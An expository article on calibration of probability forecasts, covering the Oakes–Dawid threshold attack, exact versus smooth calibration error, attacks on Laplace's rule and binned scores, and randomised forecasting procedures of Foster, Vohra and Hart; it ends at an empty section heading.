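# Threshold attacks on probability forecasts, and calibration measures that treat nearby forecasts alike

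## Calibration and the forecasting game

Calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the announced probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain, and the same should hold for every other probability the forecaster uses. Checking this takes a long record, because a 30% chance of rain on a single day is compatible with both rain and sunshine. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Philip Tetlock's tally of optimistic pundits, who gave a probability of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios, only 15% of which came true.

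Anyone who knows the forecast and controls the event can make the forecaster look badly calibrated, whatever the forecaster does, by making the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Under this threshold attack, forecasts of 49.99% and 50% lead to opposite outcomes. Researchers have responded partly by letting the forecaster randomize the forecast, and partly by using calibration measures that treat nearly identical forecasts as nearly the same.

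The usual reference for the definition of calibration is the statistician Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). From a very long run of daily forecasts, Dawid selects the days on which the forecast was "close to some given value" and computes the proportion of those days on which it rained. Repeating this for every value and plotting the proportions against the values gives the forecaster's calibration curve. The forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal. Dawid's formal version fixes a small tolerance and pools every day whose forecast lies within that tolerance of the chosen value. The test needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so nobody has to assume that a particular day had a "true" probability of rain or imagine repeating that day under constant conditions.

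Calibration is a weak requirement. Dawid points out that a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day satisfies it. In *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) give a starker example in which it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who says 100% every day in the first half and 0% every day in the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50% throughout.

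### Acting on a stranger's number

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) explains why calibration is useful, even though a forecaster who always says 50% can be calibrated. Its example is a traveller who arrives in a new city and hears the rain forecast. The locals know from years of experience which of their forecaster's numbers mean "take an umbrella", however strange the numbers are. The traveller lacks that experience, but if the forecasts in every city are calibrated, the traveller can follow a simple rule, such as taking an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 70%. A timid traveller can use 20% and an outdoors type 99%, with the same forecasts. Calibration also helps on a second visit, when a correction worked out on the first might be out of date.

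Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, assign a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 to having none on a rainy day. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with an umbrella and 0.9 × p without one, so carrying one is better when p is above 0.1. Suppose the traveller has only the forecast v from a calibrated forecaster, who may know little about the weather. It rains on a fraction v of the days with that forecast, so the average losses are the same as if v were the true chance of rain. Gopalan and Hu prove that, in every decision problem, no rule based on a calibrated forecast alone does better than treating the forecast as the true probability. They also prove the converse, that if trusting the forecasts is the best policy for every possible user, then the forecasts are calibrated.

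A user with access to the record can correct for a forecaster's miscalibration. Dawid mentions the common suggestion of reading "30%" as 20% if it rains on only 20% of the days marked 30%. This works until the forecaster changes. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose team had learned to buy more than its old, uncalibrated sales model suggested. When the company switched to a neural network that was much more accurate and also calibrated, it lost money until the team stopped buying extra.

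### Exact calibration error

Dawid's phrase "close to" doesn't specify how close, and it applies to an infinite record. Comparing forecasters over a finite number of days requires a score. Foster and Vohra get one by having the forecaster choose from a finite list of values fixed in advance, as weather services do when they forecast to one decimal place, and then checking each value separately. Later work often drops the list but still checks each value separately, so two days are grouped together only if their forecasts are identical.

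Some notation is useful here. There are T rounds, or days. In round t the forecaster announces a probability p_t, and the outcome x_t is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The residual of that round is x_t − p_t, outcome minus forecast. The exact calibration error adds up the residuals separately for each forecast value α, drops the signs of these totals, and sums them:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{\alpha}\left|\sum_{t:\,p_t=\alpha}(x_t-p_t)\right|$$

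This is called the expected calibration error (ECE) or ℓ1 calibration error. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) describe it as the most widely used measure of miscalibration. It is a total over all T rounds, though some authors divide by T to get an average, and some square the gaps between forecast and frequency.

Here it is for ten days on which the forecaster uses two values.

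| Forecast | Days | Rainy days the forecast implies | Actual rainy days | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

On the 40% days, each rainy day has a residual of +0.6 and each dry day one of −0.4, so the residuals for three rainy days and two dry ones sum to 1.8 − 0.8 = +1. The residuals on the 80% days sum to −1. The exact calibration error adds the absolute values of these two sums, giving 1 + 1 = 2, or 0.2 per round. If the formula added all the residuals before taking the absolute value, the result would be zero, because six of the ten days were rainy and the average forecast was 60%. That would hide the fact that it rained equally often after both forecasts, so the difference between 40% and 80% was useless to the traveller.

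In this literature, a forecaster counts as successful if the total error grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because the error per round then shrinks towards zero as T grows.

### The jump

Because exact calibration error keeps every forecast value separate, tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly increase it, as *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) shows. Suppose half of the T days are rainy and the forecaster says 1/2 every day. All the days share one forecast value, so the residuals of +1/2 and −1/2 cancel and the error is zero. If each day's forecast then changes by a different tiny amount, no value repeats. Each day forms its own group and contributes a residual of about 1/2, so the error rises to about T/2.

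With T = 1,000, for instance, adding t/1,000,000 to the forecast for each day t changes each forecast by at most 0.001 but raises the error from 0 to about 500. The jump stays the same size however small the changes are, so the exact calibration error is discontinuous in the forecasts.

The error can jump even when forecast values repeat. In Gopalan and Hu's version, the forecast is slightly above 1/2 on the days that turn out rainy and slightly below 1/2 on the dry ones. Each of the two values is used on half the days, yet the error per round is almost 1/2, compared with 0 for a constant forecast of 1/2. The high score is partly justified, because a user who knew the pattern could tell from the forecast whether it would rain. But the forecaster is also only a tiny change away from perfect calibration, which the score doesn't reflect.

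Because of the jump, a record can count as calibrated under Dawid's definition but not under the exact score. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call the exact score "overly fastidious" and give an example with 200 days forecast at 30.01%, of which 10 are rainy, and 100 days forecast at 29.99%, of which 80 are rainy. Pooling the days with forecasts close to 30% gives 90 rainy days out of 300, which is exactly 30%. Under the exact score, the two forecasts are treated separately. The first implies 60.02 rainy days against the actual 10, and the second implies 29.99 against the actual 80, so the total error is about 100 over the 300 days.

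Qiao and Zheng note that pooling forecasts into fixed ranges only moves the jump to the edges of the ranges. Dawid's window also has a jump at its edges, because a forecast just inside the tolerance counts in full and one just outside does not count at all. Smooth calibration error, a later measure, avoids this by changing each day's weight only gradually with its forecast. It stays close to zero in the 1,000-day example.

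### Who moves when

So far the outcomes have simply been there. The theory treats them as the moves of an opponent, in a game that Foster and Vohra introduced in 1998. In the form that Ji and Gu use, each round goes like this:

1. The forecaster and the adversary both know every forecast and every outcome of the earlier rounds.
2. The forecaster chooses p_t, possibly with the help of a random draw. At the same time the adversary chooses x_t. Neither sees the other's choice.
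3. Both choices become public, and the next round begins.

The forecaster wants the calibration error after T rounds to be low, and the adversary wants it to be high. The adversary knows the forecaster's procedure. For example, if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 30% and 60%, the adversary knows this but not how the coin landed in the current round.

The forecasting game uses an adversary because a guarantee against it holds for every sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about where they come from. A method that relies on such an assumption can do badly when the assumption is false. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) describes a simple method for steady weather, where the days are independent and each has the same unknown chance of rain. The method divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the last, and on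 every day of a block it forecasts the share of rainy days in all the earlier blocks. In steady weather its exact calibration error grows roughly like √T, and no method can do much better. But if it rains every day until the final block begins and never again after that, the method forecasts a 100% chance of rain on every day of a dry spell that makes up half the record, and its error is about T/2.

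Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities come from a single consistent distribution over all possible weather must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. His theorem does not close this gap, because it does not guarantee calibration if the distribution is wrong about the weather. The certainty is only the forecaster's, and Dawid himself thought no realistic forecaster would feel it. The adversary can also be a real person who has an interest in the forecast and controls the event.

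Liu and colleagues observe that methods built for the worst case can do worse than necessary when the weather is steady. Much of their paper is about methods that adapt to how steady it is.

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first round. It may know the forecaster's procedure in advance, but it cannot respond to the forecasts themselves. An adaptive adversary chooses each outcome based on all the earlier forecasts and outcomes. It can also ignore what it sees, so it can do anything an oblivious adversary can. A forecaster would therefore like a guarantee against adaptive adversaries, and a proof that an adversary can force a certain amount of error is stronger if it needs only an oblivious one.

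Neither adversary sees today's forecast before choosing today's outcome. Foster and Hart also study a "leaky" version of the game, in which the adversary sees the forecast p_t before choosing the outcome x_t. A leaked forecast is any forecast the adversary knows in time to act on it.

A deterministic forecaster cannot keep its forecasts secret from an adversary that knows its procedure. The same history always produces the same forecast, so the adversary can run the procedure on the record and compute today's forecast before the forecaster announces it. An oblivious adversary, which must choose all T outcomes before the game starts, can do this too. It computes the first forecast, picks the first outcome, feeds that outcome back into the procedure to get the second forecast, and continues through all T rounds. Being oblivious is therefore no handicap against a deterministic forecaster. *Self-Calibrating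 Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no forecaster who computes forecasts from a fixed prior distribution is calibrated on every sequence.

If the forecaster instead draws each forecast at random, an adversary who knows the procedure knows only how likely each forecast is. This protects the forecaster only while the draw stays hidden. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can't outguess a player who chooses by rolling a die, but can win every round if they see the roll before choosing.

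## The threshold attack on published forecasts, 1954 to 1985

Unlike a weather forecast, a public forecast of what people will do can change the outcome. A poll that shows a candidate losing may bring out more of that candidate's supporters. A forecast of high wheat prices may lead farmers to plant more wheat, which lowers the price. Some economists therefore doubted that anyone could make correct public predictions about society. If a forecaster adjusted a prediction to allow for the public's reaction, the public would react to the adjusted prediction and make it wrong too, and the same would happen after every further adjustment.

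Two papers from 1954 showed that, despite this regress, a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions vary continuously with it and the quantities stay within fixed bounds. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about the price of a commodity. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting society are those of private predictions, which the forecaster doesn't announce.

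### When a public prediction can be right

P is the published prediction, and R(P) is the result after people react to it. The prediction is correct if R(P) = P, that is, if P is a fixed point of R.

If P and R(P) are both shares between 0 and 1, the proof needs only the gap R(P) − P. The gap can't be negative at P = 0 or positive at P = 1, because R(P) is never below 0 or above 1. If R is continuous, the gap is too, so it must equal zero for some P from 0 to 1. Brouwer's theorem extends this to predictions of several quantities at once.

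Palacio-Vera's model includes people called "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid traffic jams. Suppose a radio station forecasts the share of drivers who will take a bridge, and each driver takes it only if the forecast is below a personal limit. If these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then after a forecast of P, the share of drivers who take the bridge is R(P) = 1 − P. If the station forecasts 40%, 60% of drivers take the bridge, but a forecast of 50% comes true.

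The station might not find 50% by correcting its mistakes. If it starts with 40% and always announces the previous result, its forecasts go 40%, 60%, 40%, 60% and never settle. In 1963 Roger Buck read the 1954 theorem as requiring such corrections to converge on a correct forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. The theorem is about whether a correct prediction exists, and in the bridge example one does, even though the corrections never reach it.

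Finding the correct prediction is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know R, including how far people believe the prediction, and may never learn it. Palacio-Vera also summarises a 1964 extension by Rothschild, in which the market price never reaches equilibrium if the public prediction is imperfect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

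The proof also treats shares as continuous, although drivers come in whole numbers. This matters little if the forecast and the result both change in small steps. With 1,000 drivers, the possible forecasts are 0, 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1. Suppose the result changes by at most s from one forecast to the next. At some step, the gap R(P) − P goes from zero or above to zero or below. The gap changes by at most s + 0.001 in that step, so one of the two forecasts is wrong by at most half that amount.

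A large step is a different matter. Suppose every driver has the same limit of 50%. Any forecast below 50% sends everyone across the bridge, and any forecast of 50% or more keeps everyone off it:

$$R(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P<0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } P\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

Now no forecast is correct. R takes only the values 0 and 1, so only those forecasts could be correct, but a forecast of 0 produces a result of 1 and a forecast of 1 produces a result of 0. Every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. If the limits range from 49% to 51% instead, R falls steeply but continuously, and 50% is correct again. A correct forecast exists however strong the reaction is, as long as R has no jump.

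Someone who decides whether a single yes-or-no event happens, without tossing a coin, can respond to a forecast only with a 0 or a 1. Unless they ignore the forecast, their response must jump from one to the other at some forecast value. A forecaster who can't be right about any one of these events might still hope to be right on average over many, which is what calibration requires.

### Dawid's theorem and its paradox

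Dawid approached the problem through Bayesian statistics. The forecaster in his 1982 paper is coherent, meaning that no combination of bets the forecaster considers fair is certain to lose money. Such a forecaster has a single probability distribution over all possible weather records. Each day's forecast is the probability of rain under that distribution, given everything known so far.

Dawid's theorem, that this forecaster is certain of being calibrated, applies whenever a critic selects test days by a rule that uses only information available the day before. The critic could select all days with a forecast near 30%, all odd-numbered days, or all days that follow a rainy one. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster assigns probability one to the average residual on those days going to zero. The rule can't depend on the outcome of the day itself, because a critic could then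 select only dry days and make any forecaster look bad.

The proof multiplies the residual on the nth selected day by 1/n and sums the results. Under the forecaster's distribution, each term averages zero given the past, because the forecast is the probability of rain. The variance of a 0-or-1 outcome is at most 1/4, so the nth term has a variance of at most 1/(4n²). The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the variance of the whole sum is at most π²/24, or about 0.41. A running sum of this kind, known as a martingale, converges with probability one when its variance stays bounded. A standard lemma then shows that the average of the residuals goes to zero.

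The step that gives each term an average of zero fails if an adversary picks the weather after working out the forecast.

Dawid found his own theorem troubling. Suppose a forecaster announces a median for each day's maximum temperature in Denver, a value the forecaster believes the temperature has a 50% chance of exceeding. Under a coherent distribution, these daily results behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. If the temperature then exceeds the median on 80% of a long run of days, the forecaster must treat this as an almost impossible run of luck and keep announcing medians in the same way. Correcting the medians to fit the record would be incoherent, because the forecaster had already used the record in setting them. Dawid thought a forecaster should leave some probability for anything that could seriously happen, a principle known as Cromwell's rule, and miscalibration can happen.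 He wrote that his confidence in coherence as a universal theory was "shaken".

In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but objected to Dawid's interpretation of it. He argued that coherence is a mild requirement, met even by someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. He also asked what finite record should persuade forecasters that they are miscalibrated, since no finite record can determine a long-run limit.

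Dawid saw one way to avoid the problem, which was to find a coherent distribution whose forecasts would be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. He thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that one existed.

### Oakes and Dawid in 1985

Oakes settled the question in a note of about a page. Oakes lets nature choose the chance of rain each day as a function f of that day's forecast x:

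$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x+\tfrac12 & \text{if } 0\le x\le \tfrac12\\ 1-x & \text{if } \tfrac12< x\le 1\end{cases}$$

A forecast of 30% leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% leads to a 30% chance. The function f has no fixed point. For forecasts up to and including 0.5, it is 0.5 above the forecast, and for a higher forecast x it is 1 − x, which equals x only at 0.5. Any function from the interval to itself that has no fixed point must be discontinuous, and this one jumps at 0.5. On days with a given forecast a, rain occurs independently with probability f(a), so the share of rainy days tends to f(a), which never equals a. Oakes concluded that no prior distribution is self-calibrating.

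In Oakes's construction, each day's outcome still depends on a coin toss. The simpler threshold rule, under which it rains if and only if the forecast is below 0.5, comes from Dawid's comment, which the journal printed directly after Oakes's note. Later authors usually credit Oakes and Dawid together, as Belot does in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), which uses snow instead of rain.

Oakes's function does less damage than the threshold rule. Under Oakes's function, a forecaster who says 50.01% every day faces a 49.99% chance of rain, so the exact calibration error tends to 0.0002 per round. Under Dawid's 1982 definition, which pools nearby forecasts, a forecaster can make the error tend to zero by moving towards 50% from above. For example, a forecast of 0.5 + 1/(t + 2) on day t makes the chance of rain 0.5 − 1/(t + 2). Both tend to 0.5, so the forecasts and the frequency of rain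 agree in the long run. Under the threshold rule, it never rains for this forecaster, because the forecasts always stay above 50%.

Belot states the result of the exchange using a very weak test, "high-low" calibration. The test separates days with forecasts below 0.5 from days with forecasts of 0.5 or more, and requires only that the average residual tend to zero in each group. Under the threshold rule, every day in the first group is rainy and every day in the second is dry. At least one group contains infinitely many days, and its average residual stays at least 0.5 away from zero. So no deterministic forecaster passes even this test on every sequence.

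Oakes wrote about prior distributions, while Belot's version covers every fixed procedure for turning a weather record into a forecast. The two versions are equivalent, because any such procedure gives a probability for the next day after every possible record, and multiplying these probabilities day by day defines a distribution over whole sequences. Dawid gave his comment the broader title *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*.

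### Why the error never falls below one half

In the exact calibration error, the errors on rainy and dry days with the same forecast can cancel. The threshold attack prevents this by giving all days with the same forecast the same outcome.

Let n(α) be the number of days on which the forecast is α. If α is below 0.5, it rains on all of them, and each residual is 1 − α, which is more than 0.5. If α is 0.5 or more, all of them are dry, and each residual is −α, which is at least 0.5 in size. Adding over all the values used gives

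$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{\alpha<0.5} n(\alpha)(1-\alpha)+\sum_{\alpha\ge 0.5} n(\alpha)\,\alpha\;\ge\;\frac{T}{2}.$$

The error per round is therefore at least 0.5, however long the game lasts. The forecaster's best reply is to say 50% every day, which makes every day dry and gives an error of exactly 0.5 per round. More extreme forecasts give larger errors. For example, a forecaster who says 0% every day gets rain every day and an error of 1 per round.

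The adversary only has to know, before choosing the outcome, which side of 0.5 the forecast falls on. The forecaster's method, expertise and amount of data make no difference. Foster and Hart give the same bound for leaked forecasts, which include all deterministic forecasts.

### The attack on Laplace's rule

Dawid used Laplace's rule, a simple forecasting method, as an example in 1982. If r of the first n days were rainy, the rule puts the chance of rain the next day at (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is the coherent forecast for someone who believes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the others, and who initially considers all values of that chance equally likely.

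On day 1 the record is empty, so the forecast is 1/2 and the adversary keeps the day dry. The forecast for day 2 is 1/3, and the adversary makes it rain. One of the two days has now been rainy, so the forecast returns to 1/2 and the pattern repeats.

| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Outcome | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 = 0.5000 | dry | −0.5000 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 = 0.3333 | rain | +0.6667 |
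| 3 | 1 of 2 | 2/4 = 0.5000 | dry | −0.5000 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 = 0.4000 | rain | +0.6000 |
| 99 | 49 of 98 | 50/100 = 0.5000 | dry | −0.5000 |
| 100 | 49 of 99 | 50/101 = 0.4950 | rain | +0.5050 |
| 4,999 | 2,499 of 4,998 | 2,500/5,000 = 0.5000 | dry | −0.5000 |
| 5,000 | 2,499 of 4,999 | 2,500/5,001 = 0.4999 | rain | +0.5001 |

Before every odd day, half of the earlier days were rainy, so the forecast is 0.5. Before an even day t, there has been one more dry day than rainy days, so the forecast is t/(2(t + 1)), slightly below 0.5. Half of all days are rainy, and by day 5,000 the forecasts alternate between 0.5000 and 0.4999, but the higher forecast always falls on a dry day and the lower one on a rainy day. The exact calibration error over the 5,000 days is about 2,502, or just over 0.5 per day.

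But Laplace's rule is well calibrated on this sequence under Dawid's pooled definition. Dawid showed in his 1982 paper that this is true whenever the share of rainy days tends to a limit. The forecasts then tend to the same limit, so eventually all the days fall into one pool, where forecast and frequency agree. Here both the share of rainy days and the forecasts tend to one half.

In the same paper, Dawid noted that pooling by forecast is a poor check on Laplace's rule, and suggested looking only at days that follow a rainy day. This test catches the failure, because on the adversary's sequence these days all have a forecast of 0.5 and are all dry. Someone who knew nothing about the adversary could spot the alternation within a few weeks, but Laplace's rule is based on the assumption that days are independent and does not use their order.

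### How rare are the bad sequences?

Mark Schervish, who also commented on Oakes's note in 1985, showed that every forecasting system fails high-low calibration on uncountably many sequences, so the alternating weather, though it looks contrived, is not an isolated case. Uncountably many sequences even defeat every computable forecasting method at once. Belot quotes Schervish's conclusion that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability".

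Dawid replied in a longer paper the same year that these sequences are still sparse in the sense that any computable Bayesian forecaster gives the whole collection of them a probability of zero. But, as in his 1982 theorem, that probability comes from the forecaster's own distribution.

Belot's answer uses topology, in which a set can be small or large without reference to a probability distribution. The argument uses a game in which two players take turns adding a finite stretch of weather to an endless record. The first player wins if the forecaster is high-low calibrated on the resulting record, and the second wins otherwise. The second player can always win by running the threshold attack on each turn until the average residual is at least 0.25 on the low-forecast days or below −0.25 on the high-forecast days. The first player may repair the record, but the second player spoils it again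 on her next turn, so at least one of the two averages does not converge to zero.

Because the second player has a winning strategy, the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set, which is negligible in the topological sense. In this sense, failure is typical for every forecasting system. Belot finds it odd that rationality should require a Bayesian to be certain of success at a task where success is rare among the possibilities. The game also shows that an adversary with only intermittent control can stop the forecaster from ever settling into calibration, provided each spell of control can last as long as necessary.

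### Rounding and fixed bins

Rounding Laplace's forecasts does not stop the attack, even though they end up within 0.0001 of each other. The adversary can apply the threshold rule to the rounded number, and the proof of the bound holds for any published number.

Suppose the forecaster rounds Laplace's rule to one decimal place. An unrounded value below 0.45 is published as 0.4 or less, so it rains, which pushes the next value up. A value of 0.45 or more is published as 0.5 or more, so the day is dry, which pushes the next value down. The share of rainy days settles at 45%, with a published forecast of 0.4 on rainy days and 0.5 on dry ones. The error per round tends to 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.545, so rounding slightly increases the error.

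Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, study a game in which the forecaster may use only the midpoints of equal intervals, and the score allows a tolerance of half an interval's width. With ten intervals, the permitted forecasts are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and the tolerance is 0.05. The threshold attack still defeats every deterministic forecaster. Even the forecasts nearest the cut-off, 45% and 55%, are wrong by 0.55, so an error of at least 0.5 per round remains after subtracting the tolerance.

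Another remedy changes the score instead of the forecasts. It groups forecasts into fixed bins, such as 40% up to but not including 50%, and adds up the residuals in each bin before taking the absolute value, so residuals from slightly different forecasts can cancel. But an adversary who knows the bins can put the cut-off at the edge of one.

The following general bound is derived from the proof above and is not a published theorem. Let e be any edge between two bins, and let it rain if and only if the forecast is below e. Each bin lies entirely on one side of e, so all the days in a bin have the same outcome and their residuals can't cancel. The residual is more than 1 − e when the forecast is below e, and at least e in size otherwise. The binned error per round is therefore at least the smaller of e and 1 − e. Belot's high-low test is the case of two bins that meet at 0.5.

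Ten equal bins from 0 to 1 have an edge at 0.5, so the original attack works on them unchanged. Shifting the bins so that one runs from 0.45 to 0.55 hides that attack. From day 9 on, all of Laplace's forecasts fall into the middle bin, where rainy and dry days alternate and their errors cancel. The binned error over 5,000 days totals less than 3, compared with about 2,502 on the exact score.

The adversary then moves the cut-off to 0.45. Laplace's forecasts hover around 0.45, and it rains whenever the forecast is below 0.45 and stays dry otherwise. About 45% of days are rainy, with a residual near 0.55, and the other 55% are dry, with a residual near −0.45. The two groups fall into different bins, so the error per round is about 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. The bound guarantees an error of at least 0.45 per round against any deterministic forecaster.

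Making the bins narrower doesn't help either. With m equal bins, where m is at least 2, some edge lies within 1/(2m) of 0.5, so the adversary can force an error of at least 0.5 − 1/(2m) per round. This bound is a third with three bins and about 0.45 with eleven. Very wide bins are safer, but only because they make the test weaker. If the middle bin runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the bound falls to 0.1, but days forecast at 20% then share a bin with days forecast at 80%, and a forecaster who confuses the two can still get a good score.

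## Randomised forecasts, from 1991 to today's error bounds

Rounding and binning fail because the adversary can still compute which side of a cut-off the next forecast will fall on. Drawing the forecast at random prevents this. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can bring the forecasts arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies of rain against any adversary who chooses each outcome without seeing the draw.

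They had circulated the result as a technical report in 1991. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that the paper took seven more years to appear, after many rejections from editors who thought the result "cannot be true".

### Hart's minimax proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995, during a lecture that Foster gave in Jerusalem. The proof starts from an easier game, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including the odds of any coin tosses it uses but not how they will land. Each day the forecaster can work out the chance of rain from the strategy and the record so far, and announce it, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values.

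This forecaster still makes errors, partly from rounding and partly from luck. If the N values are the midpoints of N equal intervals, rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), which adds at most T/(2N) to the exact calibration error. Luck matters because a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days rarely produces exactly 30 rainy days. Each day's outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so over n days with the same forecast, the expected size of the gap due to luck is at most √n/2. The sum of these gaps over all N values is largest when the forecaster uses each value equally often, T/N times, and it then comes to √(NT)/2. Together,

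$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}]\;\le\;\frac{T}{2N}+\frac{\sqrt{NT}}{2}.$$

When T = N³, the two terms are equal and the expected error is at most 1/N per day. With ten values, for example, the expected error over 1,000 days is at most 0.1 per day, or 100 in total. Over the same period, the threshold attack forces an error of at least 500 on any deterministic forecaster.

The real forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy. Hart solves this problem with von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games between two players who each have finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. By the theorem, a player who has a good enough reply to every random strategy of the opponent also has one random strategy that is good enough against all of them. The forecasting game is finite because it has T rounds, N possible forecasts and two possible outcomes. So a single randomised forecasting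 strategy achieves the bound against every adversary.

Hart points out that this kind of step is usually a mistake. For example, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children. The step is valid here only because the players can randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player who knows the other's choice can always win, but neither side of the coin wins against both choices. A deterministic forecaster has the same problem against the threshold attack.

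The bound is on the expected error, averaged over both players' random choices. Foster and Hart show that the forecaster can also keep the error small with probability one. The minimax proof shows that a good strategy exists, but not how to find each day's forecast.

### Choosing between two neighbours

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gave an explicit procedure. Blackwell's theorem is about a player who receives a list of scores in each round and wants the average list to approach some target. The player can do this if, for every possible current average, some random move has an expected result that does not push the average further from the target. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences* (Perchet, 2018) shows that the expected distance to the target shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square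 root of the number of rounds.

Foster's forecaster uses a grid of m values and treats the residuals at these values as the list of scores to keep near zero. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, splits the resulting error into two parts, one of order √(mT) and the other of order T/m. Hart's proof has the same two parts.

Foster and Hart's 2021 procedure is simpler and needs only arithmetic. It uses the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1, and each day the forecaster does the following:

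1. For each grid value, add up the residuals of all past days with that forecast.
2. If the total at some value is zero, forecast that value.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values with a positive total at the lower one and a negative total at the higher one.
4. Draw one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their totals.

Step 3 always succeeds. A forecast of 0 can't be too high, so its total is never negative, and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so its total is never positive. If no total is zero, the totals are positive at 0 and negative at 1, so they must switch from positive to negative between two neighbouring forecasts.

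Suppose the total is +3 at 0.4 and −2 at 0.5. This means there have been three more rainy days than the forecasts implied after forecasts of 0.4, and two fewer after forecasts of 0.5. The forecaster chooses between 0.4 and 0.5 with probabilities in the ratio 1/3 to 1/2, and so forecasts 0.4 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6.

We can see why this helps by tracking the sum of the squared totals over all grid values. When a grid value with total G receives a new residual r, the square of its total increases by 2Gr + r². The r² terms add up to at most T over the whole game. For a forecaster who says 50% every day while it always rains, the sum grows in proportion to T², so the r² terms are small by comparison and the forecaster needs to control the cross terms 2Gr.

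| Forecast drawn | Probability | Total so far | Cross term if it rains | Cross term if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | +3 | 2 × 3 × 0.6 = +3.6 | 2 × 3 × (−0.4) = −2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −2 | 2 × (−2) × 0.5 = −2.0 | 2 × (−2) × (−0.5) = +2.0 |
| Expected value | | | +0.24 | +0.24 |

The expected cross term is 0.24 whether the adversary chooses rain or no rain. In general, it equals twice the lower value's total, times the probability of drawing that value, times the distance between the two neighbouring values. Here the product is 2 × 3 × 0.4 × 0.1. A finer grid makes the term smaller.

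In the long run, this procedure's expected error per round is at most on the order of 1/√N. Foster and Hart also give a variant that replaces each total with the average residual at that value and reduces the error to 1/(2N). No procedure on this grid can guarantee less, because the adversary can set the probability of rain halfway between two adjacent grid values, and every permitted forecast is then wrong by at least 1/(2N).

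The procedure uses no information about the weather except its own past errors. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because today's forecast serves to correct for those errors. Perchet describes two ways to look at such results. They are a problem for using calibration to test experts, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the test. But they also show that some long-run features of an arbitrary sequence are predictable.

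Foster and Hart suggest that the ease of hedging may help explain why good calibration is so common in practice. In a 2019 tally by the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, nearly 108,000 forecasts gave an event a 10% chance, and the event happened in 9% of those cases. Foster and Hart don't claim that such forecasters hedge deliberately, but they think it would be worth checking whether the forecasters' new errors tend to offset their old ones.

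### An adversary who sees the draw

In the worked round, an adversary who sees the draw makes it rain after a forecast of 0.4 and keeps the day dry after 0.5. If the forecast is 0.4, the total there goes from 3 to 3.6, the exact calibration error rises by 0.6, and the cross term is +3.6. If it is 0.5, the total there goes from −2 to −2.5, the error rises by 0.5, and the cross term is +2.0. Both cross terms are well above the 0.24 average.

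This is the threshold attack again, and repeating it every day forces an error of at least T/2, as with any leaked forecast. Drawing the number at random therefore doesn't improve the exact score against this attack if the forecaster has to publish the number before people act on it. A smooth score treats nearby forecasts alike, so a forecaster who randomises only between very close values can do well on it even when the draw leaks.

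### V'yugin's limit for fixed grids

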